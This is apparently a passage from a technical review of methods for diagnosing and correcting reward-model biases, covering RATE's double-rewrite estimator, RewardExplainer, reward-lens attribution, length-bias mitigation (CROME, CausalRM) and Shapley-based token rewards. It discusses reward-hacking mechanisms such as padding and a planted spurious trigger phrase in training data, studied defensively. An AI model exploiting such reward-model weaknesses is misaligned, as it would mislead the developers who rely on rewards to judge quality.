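The target is the average treatment effect, the average change in reward from giving a response the attribute while keeping everything else fixed. Averaging over only the responses that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it, may give different results. For example, a reward model could lower the reward a lot when a helpful response is made unhelpful, but raise it only a little when an unhelpful response is made helpful.

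To get the missing version of each response, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the attribute, but it usually changed other things too. In one experiment on film reviews, the attribute was whether the review began with a vowel, which should hardly matter to a reward model. A review beginning "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" became "Picture being asked by your date". ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the original 0.064 and the rewrite 0.096. The difference of 0.032 may not be due to the vowel alone, because the rewrite also corrected the spelling.

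GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. The result, "Imagine being asked by your date", scored 0.095. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the difference between their scores, −0.001, is a much better estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel.

### The estimator and its assumptions

Let $w_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Let $y_i'$ be the rewrite, which should have the opposite value, and $y_i''$ the rewrite of the rewrite, which should have the original value again. RATE subtracts the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it, and never uses the score of the original:

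$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\big(r(y_i'')-r(y_i')\big)+\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\big(r(y_i')-r(y_i'')\big)\Big]$$

Averaging either sum separately gives the effect for that group of responses.

The proof divides a response's features into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and features $\xi$ that rewriting may alter, such as spelling. It needs two assumptions. First, each rewrite draws its altered features from the same distribution, whichever way the attribute is being changed. Second, those features add to the reward separately from everything else, so that the reward is $g(W,Z)+h(\xi)$. For a response that has the attribute, the expected difference is then

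$$g(1,Z)+\mathbb{E}[h(\xi)]-g(0,Z)-\mathbb{E}[h(\xi)] = g(1,Z)-g(0,Z)$$

This is the effect of the attribute. The errors cancel only on average, so the difference for a single response may still contain a large error.

Reber and colleagues publish examples of rewrites with their ArmoRM scores. The table shows the results of applying all three methods to these examples, in thousandths of a point. The "one rewrite" column compares each rewrite with its original.

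| Attribute | Source of the text | Examples | Naive | One rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel | film reviews | 10 | −19.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 |
| Longer | answers to questions on Reddit | 8 | +14.1 | +18.8 | +2.0 |
| Positive sentiment | film reviews | 8 | −3.3 | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| Positive sentiment | HH-RLHF replies | 10 | +14.2 | +15.8 | +20.1 |
| Helpful | HelpSteer, a rated set of responses | 8 | +63.6 | +33.4 | +4.2 |

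Eight or ten texts are far too few to measure ArmoRM's preferences, but they show how much the choice of method matters. In the vowel examples, the naive estimate is large and negative because the typos are concentrated in reviews that began with a vowel. In the length examples, GPT-4o tidied casual writing whether it was lengthening or shortening the text ("ssd's" became "SSDs"), and most of the apparent reward for length disappears when both versions are tidy.

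### Tests with a known or constant answer

For one test, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. Because the classifier is accurate, they assumed that making a film review longer would have almost no effect on its score. They built eleven datasets of about 9,100 reviews each. In the first, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long. The association between length and positive sentiment grew in steps across the datasets, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of the effect of length became large, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

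A similar test used ArmoRM and 5,148 HelpSteer responses, with complex responses increasingly common among the helpful ones. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, but it should be positive and shouldn't depend on how the researchers sampled the data. As the correlation between complexity and helpfulness increased, the naive estimate rose, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant. RATE's estimate changed less than the single rewrite's.

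A constant estimate is weaker evidence of accuracy than one that matches a known answer. Both rewriting methods compare a text with another version of itself, so correlations across different texts are unlikely to affect their estimates much, even if every rewrite introduces the same error. Tests where the true effect is near zero therefore give better evidence of whether the second rewrite removes that error.

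### Results on public reward models

Reber and colleagues applied the naive method and RATE to several high-ranking public reward models. The length comparison is the most useful to a developer because one model, NCSOFT's OffsetBias, was built to correct biases in another, FsfairX.

| Reward model | Naive estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Overstates the reward for length | A smaller reward for length |
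| OffsetBias | Differs from RATE across attributes | Length bias removed, but complexity penalised |
| ArmoRM | Differs from RATE across attributes | Length bias reduced, with no active penalty for complexity |

Part of the length bias attributed to FsfairX may therefore have come from other features of long answers in the evaluation data. A developer would want to find a side effect like OffsetBias's penalty for complexity before training a policy. Reber and colleagues used the estimates only to diagnose reward models, not to correct them. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use.

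### Errors that a second rewrite leaves in place

The first assumption fails when a side effect depends on the direction of the change. When asked to make an HH-RLHF reply negative, GPT-4o changed "is able to" to "is unable to" in a statement about a degree preparing students. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the statement positive again. RATE attributes all of the 0.070 difference between the rewrites to sentiment, though the negative version also makes a different factual claim.

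RATE will make the opposite error, understating an attribute's effect, when a rewriter can remove the attribute but not restore it. GPT-4o turned a summary of treatments for anxiety into "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this helpful again, it treated the sentence as a message to itself and asked for more details. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. Across the seven helpful responses behind the table's last row, the first rewrite lowered the score by 0.038 on average and the second recovered none of it. Giving the rewriter the user's prompt might help, but Reber and colleagues gave theirs only the response.

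Improvements from rewriting can also accumulate. If every rewrite adds polish worth $d$ points, the second rewrite gains $2d$ and the first only $d$. RATE is then too high by $d$ for responses that began with the attribute and too low by $d$ for the others. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are the same size, so it helps to check each group's average separately.

Some rewrites fail to change the attribute. Two of the three reviews that should have lost their initial vowel kept it, and such failures pull an estimate towards zero. An attribute can also be undefined for a text. For example, a pair of sentiment rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes "always the same size" into one about folding them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples, revised their instructions and avoided datasets where the attribute often made no sense.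 They also found that models with safety training tended to avoid making text less helpful.

### Explanations without a preset list

RATE and an earlier method from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) both measure attributes that someone has already thought of. The earlier method explains why a reward model preferred one response to another. For each of 15 attributes, including clarity, verbosity and harmlessness, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then makes the preferred response worse or the rejected one better, concentrating on those words. If the preference flips, the new text is a counterfactual. Otherwise, it is a "semifactual". In the paper's example about exam advice, a vaguer answer scored lower but was still preferred, while an answer that encouraged cheating was not.

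Whether a preference flips depends on the original gap between the two responses' rewards as well as on the attribute, so counting flips is a rougher measure of the attribute's effect than RATE's average difference in reward. Comparing an original with a single rewrite also includes the effects of the rewriter's other changes.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose explanations in its own words. It receives a prompt and two responses scored by a reward model, and lists features that might account for the difference, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. He and colleagues call these features mechanisms. Training has two stages:

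1. The explainer learns from mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote for other response pairs.
2. It proposes several mechanisms per pair, and another language model tests each one with two rewrites. One adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward. The other removes the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower it. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer mechanisms that passed both tests to ones that didn't.

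Requiring success on both tests gives some protection against imperfect rewrites. General polish would raise the reward in both cases, making the addition test easier to pass and the removal test harder. In eight of the nine combinations of reward model and fully trained explainer, additions succeeded more often than removals, as one would expect if polish still had some effect.

He and colleagues evaluated three mechanisms for each of 300 new response pairs, with a different rewriting model from the one used in training. The table shows the percentage of mechanisms that passed both tests when Alibaba's Qwen3-4B was the explainer.

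| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer after stage 1 | Explainer after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the rewrites clearly helped, but even in the best combination, only 48.4% of the proposed mechanisms passed every test. The same explainer's mechanisms for FsfairX were enough to predict the reward model's preferred response 91.6% of the time. An explanation can therefore predict which response wins without identifying why, just as "certainly" predicted wins without causing them. The rewriting test is worth keeping in such tools to filter out explanations that fail it.

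He and colleagues examined 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and identified six mechanisms that could reward style over substance, including padding, repeating the user's details back, broadening the scope beyond the question, and adding precise-sounding uncertainty. The explainer works without a fixed list of attributes, but its findings still depend partly on what researchers already suspected, because its training data deliberately included two datasets about reward hacking, one of them built by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

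He and colleagues also used the mechanisms to repair the reward models. They added them to rejected responses and fine-tuned each model to keep preferring the better response. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, FsfairX's score rose from 70.2% to 77.8% and RM-Mistral-7B's from 70.2% to 78.7%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the scores to 74.8% and 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for less than half of the improvement. The Skywork model gained only one point. In these experiments, they did not train a policy with the repaired reward models.

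### Tracing a score to internal components

A developer with access to a reward model's weights can look inside it instead of editing text. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes an open-source library for this purpose. A typical reward model calculates its score from a list of numbers $h$ at the last token, by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding them up. Since $h$ is itself a sum of contributions $c_k$ from the model's components, the score is too, apart from a final normalisation that the library folds into the weights:

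$$r = w^\top h + b = w^\top h_0 + \sum_k w^\top c_k + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial representation of the last token, $b$ is a constant, and $w^\top c_k$ is component $k$'s attribution score. The two models Nadaf studied, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and ArmoRM, each have 64 components: 32 attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and 32 feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

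An attribution score measures a component's direct contribution to the sum. Changing the component also has indirect effects, through the resulting changes in later components. Nadaf measured the total effect with activation patching, which meant replacing each component's activity on a preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and recalculating the reward. If attributions predicted these effects, the rankings of the 64 components by attribution and by effect would be strongly correlated. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

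| Type of response pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The attributions don't match the effects measured by patching. For helpfulness in Skywork, the last feed-forward block had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but a patching effect near zero. The first feed-forward block had the largest patching effect, 30.3 points. According to Nadaf, parallel paths can compensate for the loss of a late block, whereas every later block depends on the early ones.

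Each correlation comes from a single response pair, so the exact values mean little. Patching is also an imperfect standard. An effect of 30.3 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between the responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Combining early activity from one response with the rest of the computation from another probably puts the model in a state that no real text would produce, as a blank in the middle of a sentence does. Nadaf acknowledges this problem, and the library includes a check for unusual states.

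Attributions and interventions agreed better for directions that represent a concept, such as verbosity or confidence, in a model's internal activity. In Skywork, the six concept directions closest to that of the reward weights also raised the score most when Nadaf added them to the activity, and the two rankings had the same order. This agreement is less impressive if the addition happened near the output, where arithmetic alone would guarantee it.

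Adding the verbosity and confidence directions raised Skywork's score, but in the library's set of edited texts, the longer and more confident versions scored lower. There were only three text pairs for length and two for confidence, so the edits may be unrepresentative. Even so, a developer can't assume that adding an internal direction labelled "verbosity" changes the score in the same way as lengthening the answer.

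### Rewriting a phrase or replacing a token

Rewriting a phrase or a whole response is more informative than changing one token when several words express the same property. If an answer contains "certainly", "clearly" and "without doubt", removing any one of them may leave the score unchanged because the other two still make the answer sound confident. Testing them one at a time would then suggest that none of them matters, while removing all three could lower the score by a full point. A rewrite can also adjust the grammar around a changed word, so the measured effect doesn't include a penalty for a broken sentence.

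Rewriting a response creates two problems that replacing one token in a fixed text avoids. First, it is uncertain which words changed the reward. If a less confident version scores lower, the cause may be a missing "certainly", an added "perhaps" or a weakened claim. Dividing the change in reward among the words would need a further rule, such as Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over different combinations of the other words. Second, the attribute being changed is only as precise as the rewriting instruction, because "more helpful" can mean clearer, longer or more accurate.

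A developer can use a rewrite to find a property that affects the reward, then look for the smallest edit that reproduces the change in score. He et al. illustrate assertive wording by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". If that edit moves the score as much as asking the rewriter for more assertive language does, the developer has traced the effect to one word in that sentence. If it doesn't, the developer needs to check the rewriter's other changes before penalising "should".

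## Finding and removing a reward model's preference for length

Every token makes a response one token longer, so no single word accounts for a reward model's preference for length. The preference also looks different depending on which token effects a developer examines.

### Length in token scores and in advantages

Some methods score each token and add the scores to get the reward for the whole response. If the average token score is above zero, longer responses tend to get higher rewards. At an average of 0.01, another 100 tokens add one point on average, even if they don't improve the response. Averaging the token scores is enough to detect this preference for length.

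Advantages can't reveal it this way because they average to zero over the policy's choices at every step. The preference appears in the decision to stop. A language model ends its response by choosing a special end token, which competes with every other token at each step. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the policy stops with probability 0.02 at each step and stopping has an advantage of −0.10. The other tokens must then average

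$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.10}{0.98} \approx +0.002$$

each, or about 0.2 over 100 tokens.

A reward model that gave 0.002 points for every token, regardless of content, would produce these figures. With a 2% chance of stopping at each step, the policy writes another 49 tokens on average, so stopping now loses 49 × 0.002 ≈ 0.10 points. The advantages over a whole response, including the decision to stop, add up to zero if the response has the average length and to more than zero if it is longer.

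An effect of 0.002 per word is too small to notice, so an analyst who looked only at words would probably miss the preference. The effect of stopping is 50 times as large. It also doesn't fade as responses get longer, unlike the advantage of a stock phrase that the policy comes to use every time. If training halves the chance of stopping to 0.01, the policy writes another 99 tokens on average, and the advantage of stopping falls to −0.20.

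A negative advantage for stopping is appropriate when the answer is unfinished, such as a recipe that stops halfway, but not when the answer is complete. To distinguish a preference for length from a preference for finished answers, one has to vary length and content separately.

### Rewriting answers to a different length

RATE varies length by rewriting responses, but only to measure its effect. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use rewrites to retrain the reward model. This is counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding constructed counterfactual pairs to the training data. They started with a public collection of 699,000 preference pairs, kept those in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the responses in two ways:

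- **Same content, different length.** The rewriter adds or removes filler sentences, redundant phrases and repetition, or it paraphrases or changes the format. The new version should match the length of the other response in the pair.
- **Different content, similar length.** The rewriter removes details, adds examples, replaces facts or turns figurative language into literal statements.

"Similar length" means that two responses fall in the same one of five bins. The shortest bin ends at about 41 tokens, and the longest runs from 377 to 5,220.

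Kim and colleagues discarded the original preference labels and scored the responses with a reference model, OpenLLaMA-3B. If the model prefers a long response A to a short response B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length, the preference has flipped, and Kim and colleagues attribute the original choice to length. They flagged a pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites caused a flip, which gave 23,651 biased pairs out of 49,861, or 47%.

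The flagged pairs supplied two kinds of training example. The 198,778 flipped comparisons train the reward model to prefer B over the shortened A. Another 213,699 examples train it to prefer a response over a version of it with altered content and similar length, which Kim and colleagues assume is worse. They used the combined data to fine-tune both OpenLLaMA-3B and an existing reward model built on it.

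No person judged the new pairs, so the quality of the labels depends on the reference model and the rewriter. The paper elsewhere describes OpenLLaMA-3B as a base language model without preference training, so it is unclear why its scores should be a good guide to quality. The assumption that altered content is worse is also doubtful. In an example from a longer version of the paper (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025), the rewriter expands an answer about a singer by naming two of his hit songs. Training the reward model to prefer the original would teach it to penalise relevant detail.

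A classifier was supposed to remove rewrites that had changed the wrong property, but it kept about 99% of them. Kim and colleagues had trained it on the same rewrites, labelling every "same content" rewrite as equivalent to its original and every "different content" rewrite as different. It could therefore learn to recognize which instruction GPT-4o-mini had received without learning to recognize whether the meaning had stayed the same.

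In the pairs with altered content, which make up about half of the training data, the original is always labelled better than a GPT-4o-mini rewrite. A reward model could therefore also fit these labels by learning to recognise and penalise GPT-4o-mini's style. Using two rewrites in each pair, as RATE does, would remove most of this cue.

### Less length bias, but accuracy near chance

Kim and colleagues tested for length bias using human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They selected comparisons in which the preferred answer was at least two length bins shorter than the other. They also used two versions of RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent. ODIN, an earlier method, trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality.

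| Reward model | Much shorter answer preferred | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Existing reward model | 24.9 | 48.6 | 29.3 |
| ODIN | 46.3 | 49.6 | 21.9 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, fine-tuned on the new pairs | 50.8 | 48.6 | 27.8 |
| Existing reward model, fine-tuned on the new pairs | 49.3 | 50.6 | 27.6 |

The existing reward model scored the longer answer higher in three quarters of cases where people had preferred a much shorter one. Full fine-tuning reduced this to about half, largely removing the bias on this test. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters made no difference, and the model still agreed with people's preferences in just 24.8% of cases.

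However, random guessing would do equally well on this test, and the RewardBench results give little sign that the new models do better than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 71.8% to 49.1% and raised accuracy on safety from 33.4% to 52.9%. Kim and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as more balanced across categories, but both scores are close to chance. On RewardBench 2, they report an average of 25.0% for the existing model, but its five category scores average 29.3%, the figure in the table. By that calculation, it was more accurate than either fully fine-tuned model.

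Kim and colleagues also trained policies with these reward models, using PPO and the same starting model. They compared the policies' answers with those of Llama 2 7B, which was also the judge, according to the longer version of the paper. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often a policy would win if its answers were the same length as its opponent's.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
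|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO with the existing reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO with ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO with fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |
| PPO with the fine-tuned existing reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The names of the last two policies are swapped in the longer version's individual runs, so the difference between them means little. Both wrote answers about half as long as those of the policy trained with the existing reward model, and both won at least as often. The large gain in the length-controlled figure depends on the regression. Without it, the gain is two to four percentage points, and it shrinks to about one point when Llama 3 or 3.1 replaces Llama 2.

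The new reward models probably penalise length, or something that accompanies it in this policy's answers. Before PPO, the starting model's answers were already as long as those of the policy trained with the biased reward model, and training with the new reward models halved them. Removing a preference for length doesn't explain this drop, because a reward that didn't depend on length wouldn't directly push PPO towards shorter answers.

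Shortness alone doesn't explain the win rates, because ODIN's answers were even shorter and won much less often. But ODIN's policy was trained with different software and settings, so that comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. A better control would be a reward model trained on the same rewritten pairs with randomly assigned labels. If a policy trained with that reward model improved as much, the labels wouldn't be responsible for the improvement.

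### Training without naming the spurious feature

Kim and colleagues could construct their pairs only because they already suspected a preference for length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes CROME, a method that doesn't require a list of suspected cues. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers call these qualities causal because they assume the true reward depends only on them.

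These edits can change length as well. If Gemini makes an explanation clearer by adding 50 words, the reward model may learn to like the extra words instead of the clarity. CROME therefore uses the same two explanations again, this time as answers to an unrelated question. Neither is any use there, so the researchers label the pair a tie. They do the same with pairs from the original preference data. For a tie, training minimises

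$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points, so the reward model learns not to pay for any difference between two irrelevant answers, including a difference in length.

Ties on unrelated questions may not be enough to remove a length preference. A reward model could give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still add points for length to relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties on the original question. In one version, the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. These ties cover relevant answers, but they are valid only if the content does match.

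The theoretical argument for CROME doesn't cover length well either. It assumes perfect edits and requires that changing a causal quality doesn't change any spurious feature. A more complete explanation is usually longer, which violates that requirement.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that doesn't rely on rewriting. An ordinary reward model calculates its score from an internal list of numbers, $h$. CausalRM converts $h$ into two shorter lists, one of 128 numbers meant to represent what determines quality and one of 512 meant to represent everything else, such as length. Only the first list affects the reward.

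Several terms in the training loss encourage this separation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_c\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda_n\mathcal{L}_n$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second comes from an adversary, a small extra model that learns to predict the preferred response from the second list. The rest of the model learns to make those predictions fail. The third term requires the two lists together to reconstruct $h$, so that information isn't lost. The last two limit how much information each list carries. The $\lambda$ factors set the strength of each term.

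This loss separates information that predicts the label from information that doesn't, which is different from separating causes from spurious cues. If raters chose the longer response in most training pairs, length helps predict their choices. The adversary pushes length out of the second list, and keeping it in the first lowers the preference loss. The limit on the first list counteracts this only if length adds little to what the other features already predict.

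Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causes from observed preferences is an open problem. They offer a proof that their method can identify the right features if the features vary in certain ways and certain relationships stay constant. It is hard to check whether ordinary preference data meet those conditions.

### Gains on RewardBench, reWordBench and maths

Srivastava and colleagues trained CROME on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared it with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds less targeted synthetic pairs. They tested one design that scores each response separately, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and another that takes both responses together and predicts which is better. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy in percent.

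| Base model | Design | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | separate scores | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | direct comparison | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | separate scores | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | direct comparison | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | separate scores | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | direct comparison | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

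CROME beat RRM in all six cases, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Most of the gain came from safety, where it led by 6.5 to 12.4 points, and from reasoning. On ordinary chat, where length and style might matter most, it did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six cases.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, rewords or reformats RewardBench's inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. With the larger Gemma model and direct comparison, CROME was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change, with an overall gain of up to 9.1%. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its lead on reWordBench comes from being more accurate on the original inputs.

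The tied pairs contributed to these results, since every version that included them did better than one trained on the quality edits alone. Ties on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and ties with matched content gave the best on reWordBench. The gains don't depend entirely on Gemini. When an open model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the edits, CROME reached 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 82.5% and 64.7% for RRM.

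In their main experiments, Srivastava and colleagues had a fixed model write several answers and let each reward model pick the best, rather than using CROME for reinforcement learning. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice 44.8% of the time and the standard reward model's choice 21.9% of the time, with ties for the rest. Picking from 32 answers exploits a reward model's weaknesses to some extent, but much less than thousands of training updates would. The experiments also don't measure length bias separately, so they are stronger evidence that CROME improves reward models than that it removes a preference for length.

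The evidence on length is more direct for CausalRM. Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions to maths problems by length and calculated the average reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for a method that penalises differences in reward between length groups, even though the last two were set up in advance to control for length. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

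In this test, the competing reward models tended to give longer solutions lower rewards, so CausalRM was reducing a preference for short answers. The comparison is also observational, and long solutions usually belong to different problems from short ones. Training on pairs only constrains the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could give all answers to hard problems lower scores without penalising length. Padding and shortening the same solution would be a better test.

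A test with a planted cue is more convincing, although it doesn't concern length. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. The phrase doesn't make a response better, but it strongly predicts the label. In the test data, they added it to either response with a 30% chance. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source by 11.4 percentage points, and CausalRM's by 1.7. The separation can thus work even when the cue predicts the label and no term in the loss marks it as spurious.

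CausalRM also produced better policies. After PPO on maths problems, the policy trained with it got the final answer right on 74.0% of problems from the training sources and 89.6% of problems from other datasets. The figures were 67.8% and 83.1% with a standard reward model, and 72.5% and 88.5% with the strongest competitor. These answers were checked against known solutions rather than judged by a language model, so this is better evidence of a real improvement than there is for the other two methods. It doesn't establish that reduced sensitivity to length caused the improvement, because the reward model also became more accurate in other ways.

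### Keeping the length that carries content

Removing every association between length and reward would train the policy to leave out warnings, steps and examples that readers need. Each of the three methods is a different attempt to reward information without rewarding padding.

Kim and colleagues accept a preference for a longer answer if its content is better. To test for padding, they rewrite the longer answer at the length of the shorter one and check whether it still wins. This works when the longer answer repeats itself, but not when the extra length carries information, because the rewriter has to drop some of it. The method allows pairs up to three bins apart, so a 300-token response may have to be cut to 40 tokens. If the shortened response loses because it is less informative, the method still counts the flip as evidence of length bias. The resulting training example would teach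 the reward model to undervalue the fuller answer's content.

CROME is better at preserving useful length because its edits can lengthen an answer when an improvement requires it. When an edit adds a missing step to a proof, the reward model learns to prefer the longer version. The same two proofs are labelled a tie when paired with an unrelated question, such as one about cooking, so the model should reward the extra length only when it helps to answer the question. This depends on Gemini correctly identifying which steps are needed. If it treats wordier answers as more thorough, the edits will reinforce the bias toward length.

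CausalRM uses the preference labels to select the features that determine the reward. If raters chose longer answers because they were more complete, it should select features that represent completeness. To test whether the reward still responds to content, Yang and colleagues changed the final answer in maths solutions, and CausalRM's reward changed more than the other models' did. That is reassuring for mathematics, where one number can determine whether a solution is right. But in open-ended dialogue, the labels themselves may reflect a preference for padding, and CausalRM has no independent information to correct them.

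A developer could check all three methods with a small set of edited answers. An editor would write two longer versions of each complete short answer, both the same length, one with added filler and the other with added useful information. People would then confirm which additions were useful. A good reward model would score the informative version above the original and the padded version no higher than the original. The score difference between the two longer versions measures the effect of information at a fixed length, and the score difference between the padded version and the original measures the effect of padding.

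During policy training, a developer could check for a length preference with less compute by testing the decision to stop. The developer would cut responses at the point where the question has been fully answered, let the policy continue from there several times, and compare the reward for stopping with the average reward over the policy's own choices. If stopping has a negative advantage and the continuations add nothing useful, the reward model is rewarding unnecessary length.

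## Dividing a response's reward among its tokens during reinforcement learning

The methods for removing a length preference change the reward model. Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and divide its score among the response's tokens during reinforcement learning.

### Why one reward at the end makes learning noisy

Suppose a word raises the reward by 0.1 points on average, and everything else in the responses makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 1. Measuring an effect of that size at two standard errors from zero takes about 800 responses with the word and 800 without it. The same noise affects policy training, because a single reward multiplies the update for every token. If each token contributed independently to the reward, the reward for a response ten times as long would have ten times the variance, and learning about any one token would take ten times as many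 samples.

PPO reduces the noise by using a value function to predict the reward from the text so far, then subtracting that prediction. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this prediction is poor early in training, so most tokens in a response get an advantage with the same sign. A false sentence in a good answer then becomes more probable along with the rest.

PPO evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onward. If a response's reward were divided among its tokens, the parts assigned to earlier tokens would no longer add noise to the update for a later one, but this helps only if the division is sensible.

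### Shapley values for a two-word response

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, divide the reward using SHAP and LIME, two established methods for explaining a model's output. Both methods mask different sets of tokens, score each masked text with the reward model, and fit a simple sum to the scores:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

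Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and $\phi_i$ is the token's attribution score. The methods differ in how they weight each masked text in the fit.

SHAP chooses the weights so that the scores are Shapley values. As an invented example, a reward model scores four versions of the answer "Certainly Paris" to a question about the capital of France:

| Text | Reward |
|---|---|
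| ___ ___ | 0 |
| Certainly ___ | −0.4 |
| ___ Paris | 1.0 |
| Certainly Paris | 2.0 |

A word's Shapley value is the average change in reward from adding it, across all possible orders of adding the words. "Certainly" changes the reward by −0.4 if it is added first and by +1.0 if "Paris" is already there, so its value is 0.3. "Paris" raises the reward by 1.0 if it is added first and by 2.4 if "Certainly" is already there, so its value is 1.7. The two values add up to the full reward of 2.0.

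Together, "Certainly" and "Paris" add 1.4 points more to the reward than the sum of what each adds alone. Shapley values split this bonus equally between the two words, while masking effects in the finished answer count it twice. Removing "Certainly" lowers the reward by 1.0 and removing "Paris" lowers it by 2.4, for a total of 3.4. A Shapley value is an average of masking effects, most of them measured in incomplete texts. On average, these texts are missing half of the other tokens, and reward models are rarely trained on such text.

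LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original. Its score for "Certainly" would lie between 0.3 and 1.0, depending on how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed.

Exact Shapley values for a 20-token response would require scoring more than a million masked texts. Koo and colleagues instead use Owen values, which treat groups of tokens as units. The number of scores needed is then proportional to the square of the response's length. Owen values generally depend on how the tokens are grouped, although Koo and colleagues describe them as equivalent to Shapley values. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them as an approximation.

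### From attribution scores to rewards

Koo and colleagues use a softmax to turn the tokens' attribution scores into positive shares that add up to 1, then multiply each share by the response's reward to get that token's reward. In the example, "Certainly" gets a share of 0.20 and "Paris" 0.80, so their rewards are 0.40 and 1.60 points.

The softmax loses the sign of the scores because it turns even negative ones into positive shares. Suppose the answer "Paris, idiot" has a reward of −2, with a score of 1 for "Paris" and −3 for "idiot". The shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so "Paris" receives −1.96 and the insult only −0.04. PPO evaluates the last word by its own reward, so this division removes almost the entire penalty for the insult. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Shapley values themselves as rewards, usually for phrases or sentences to save computation.

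The final reward for each token is a mixture:

$$r'_t = w_1 \cdot \text{share}_t \cdot r(x,y) + w_2 \cdot r(x,y)\,[t=T], \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

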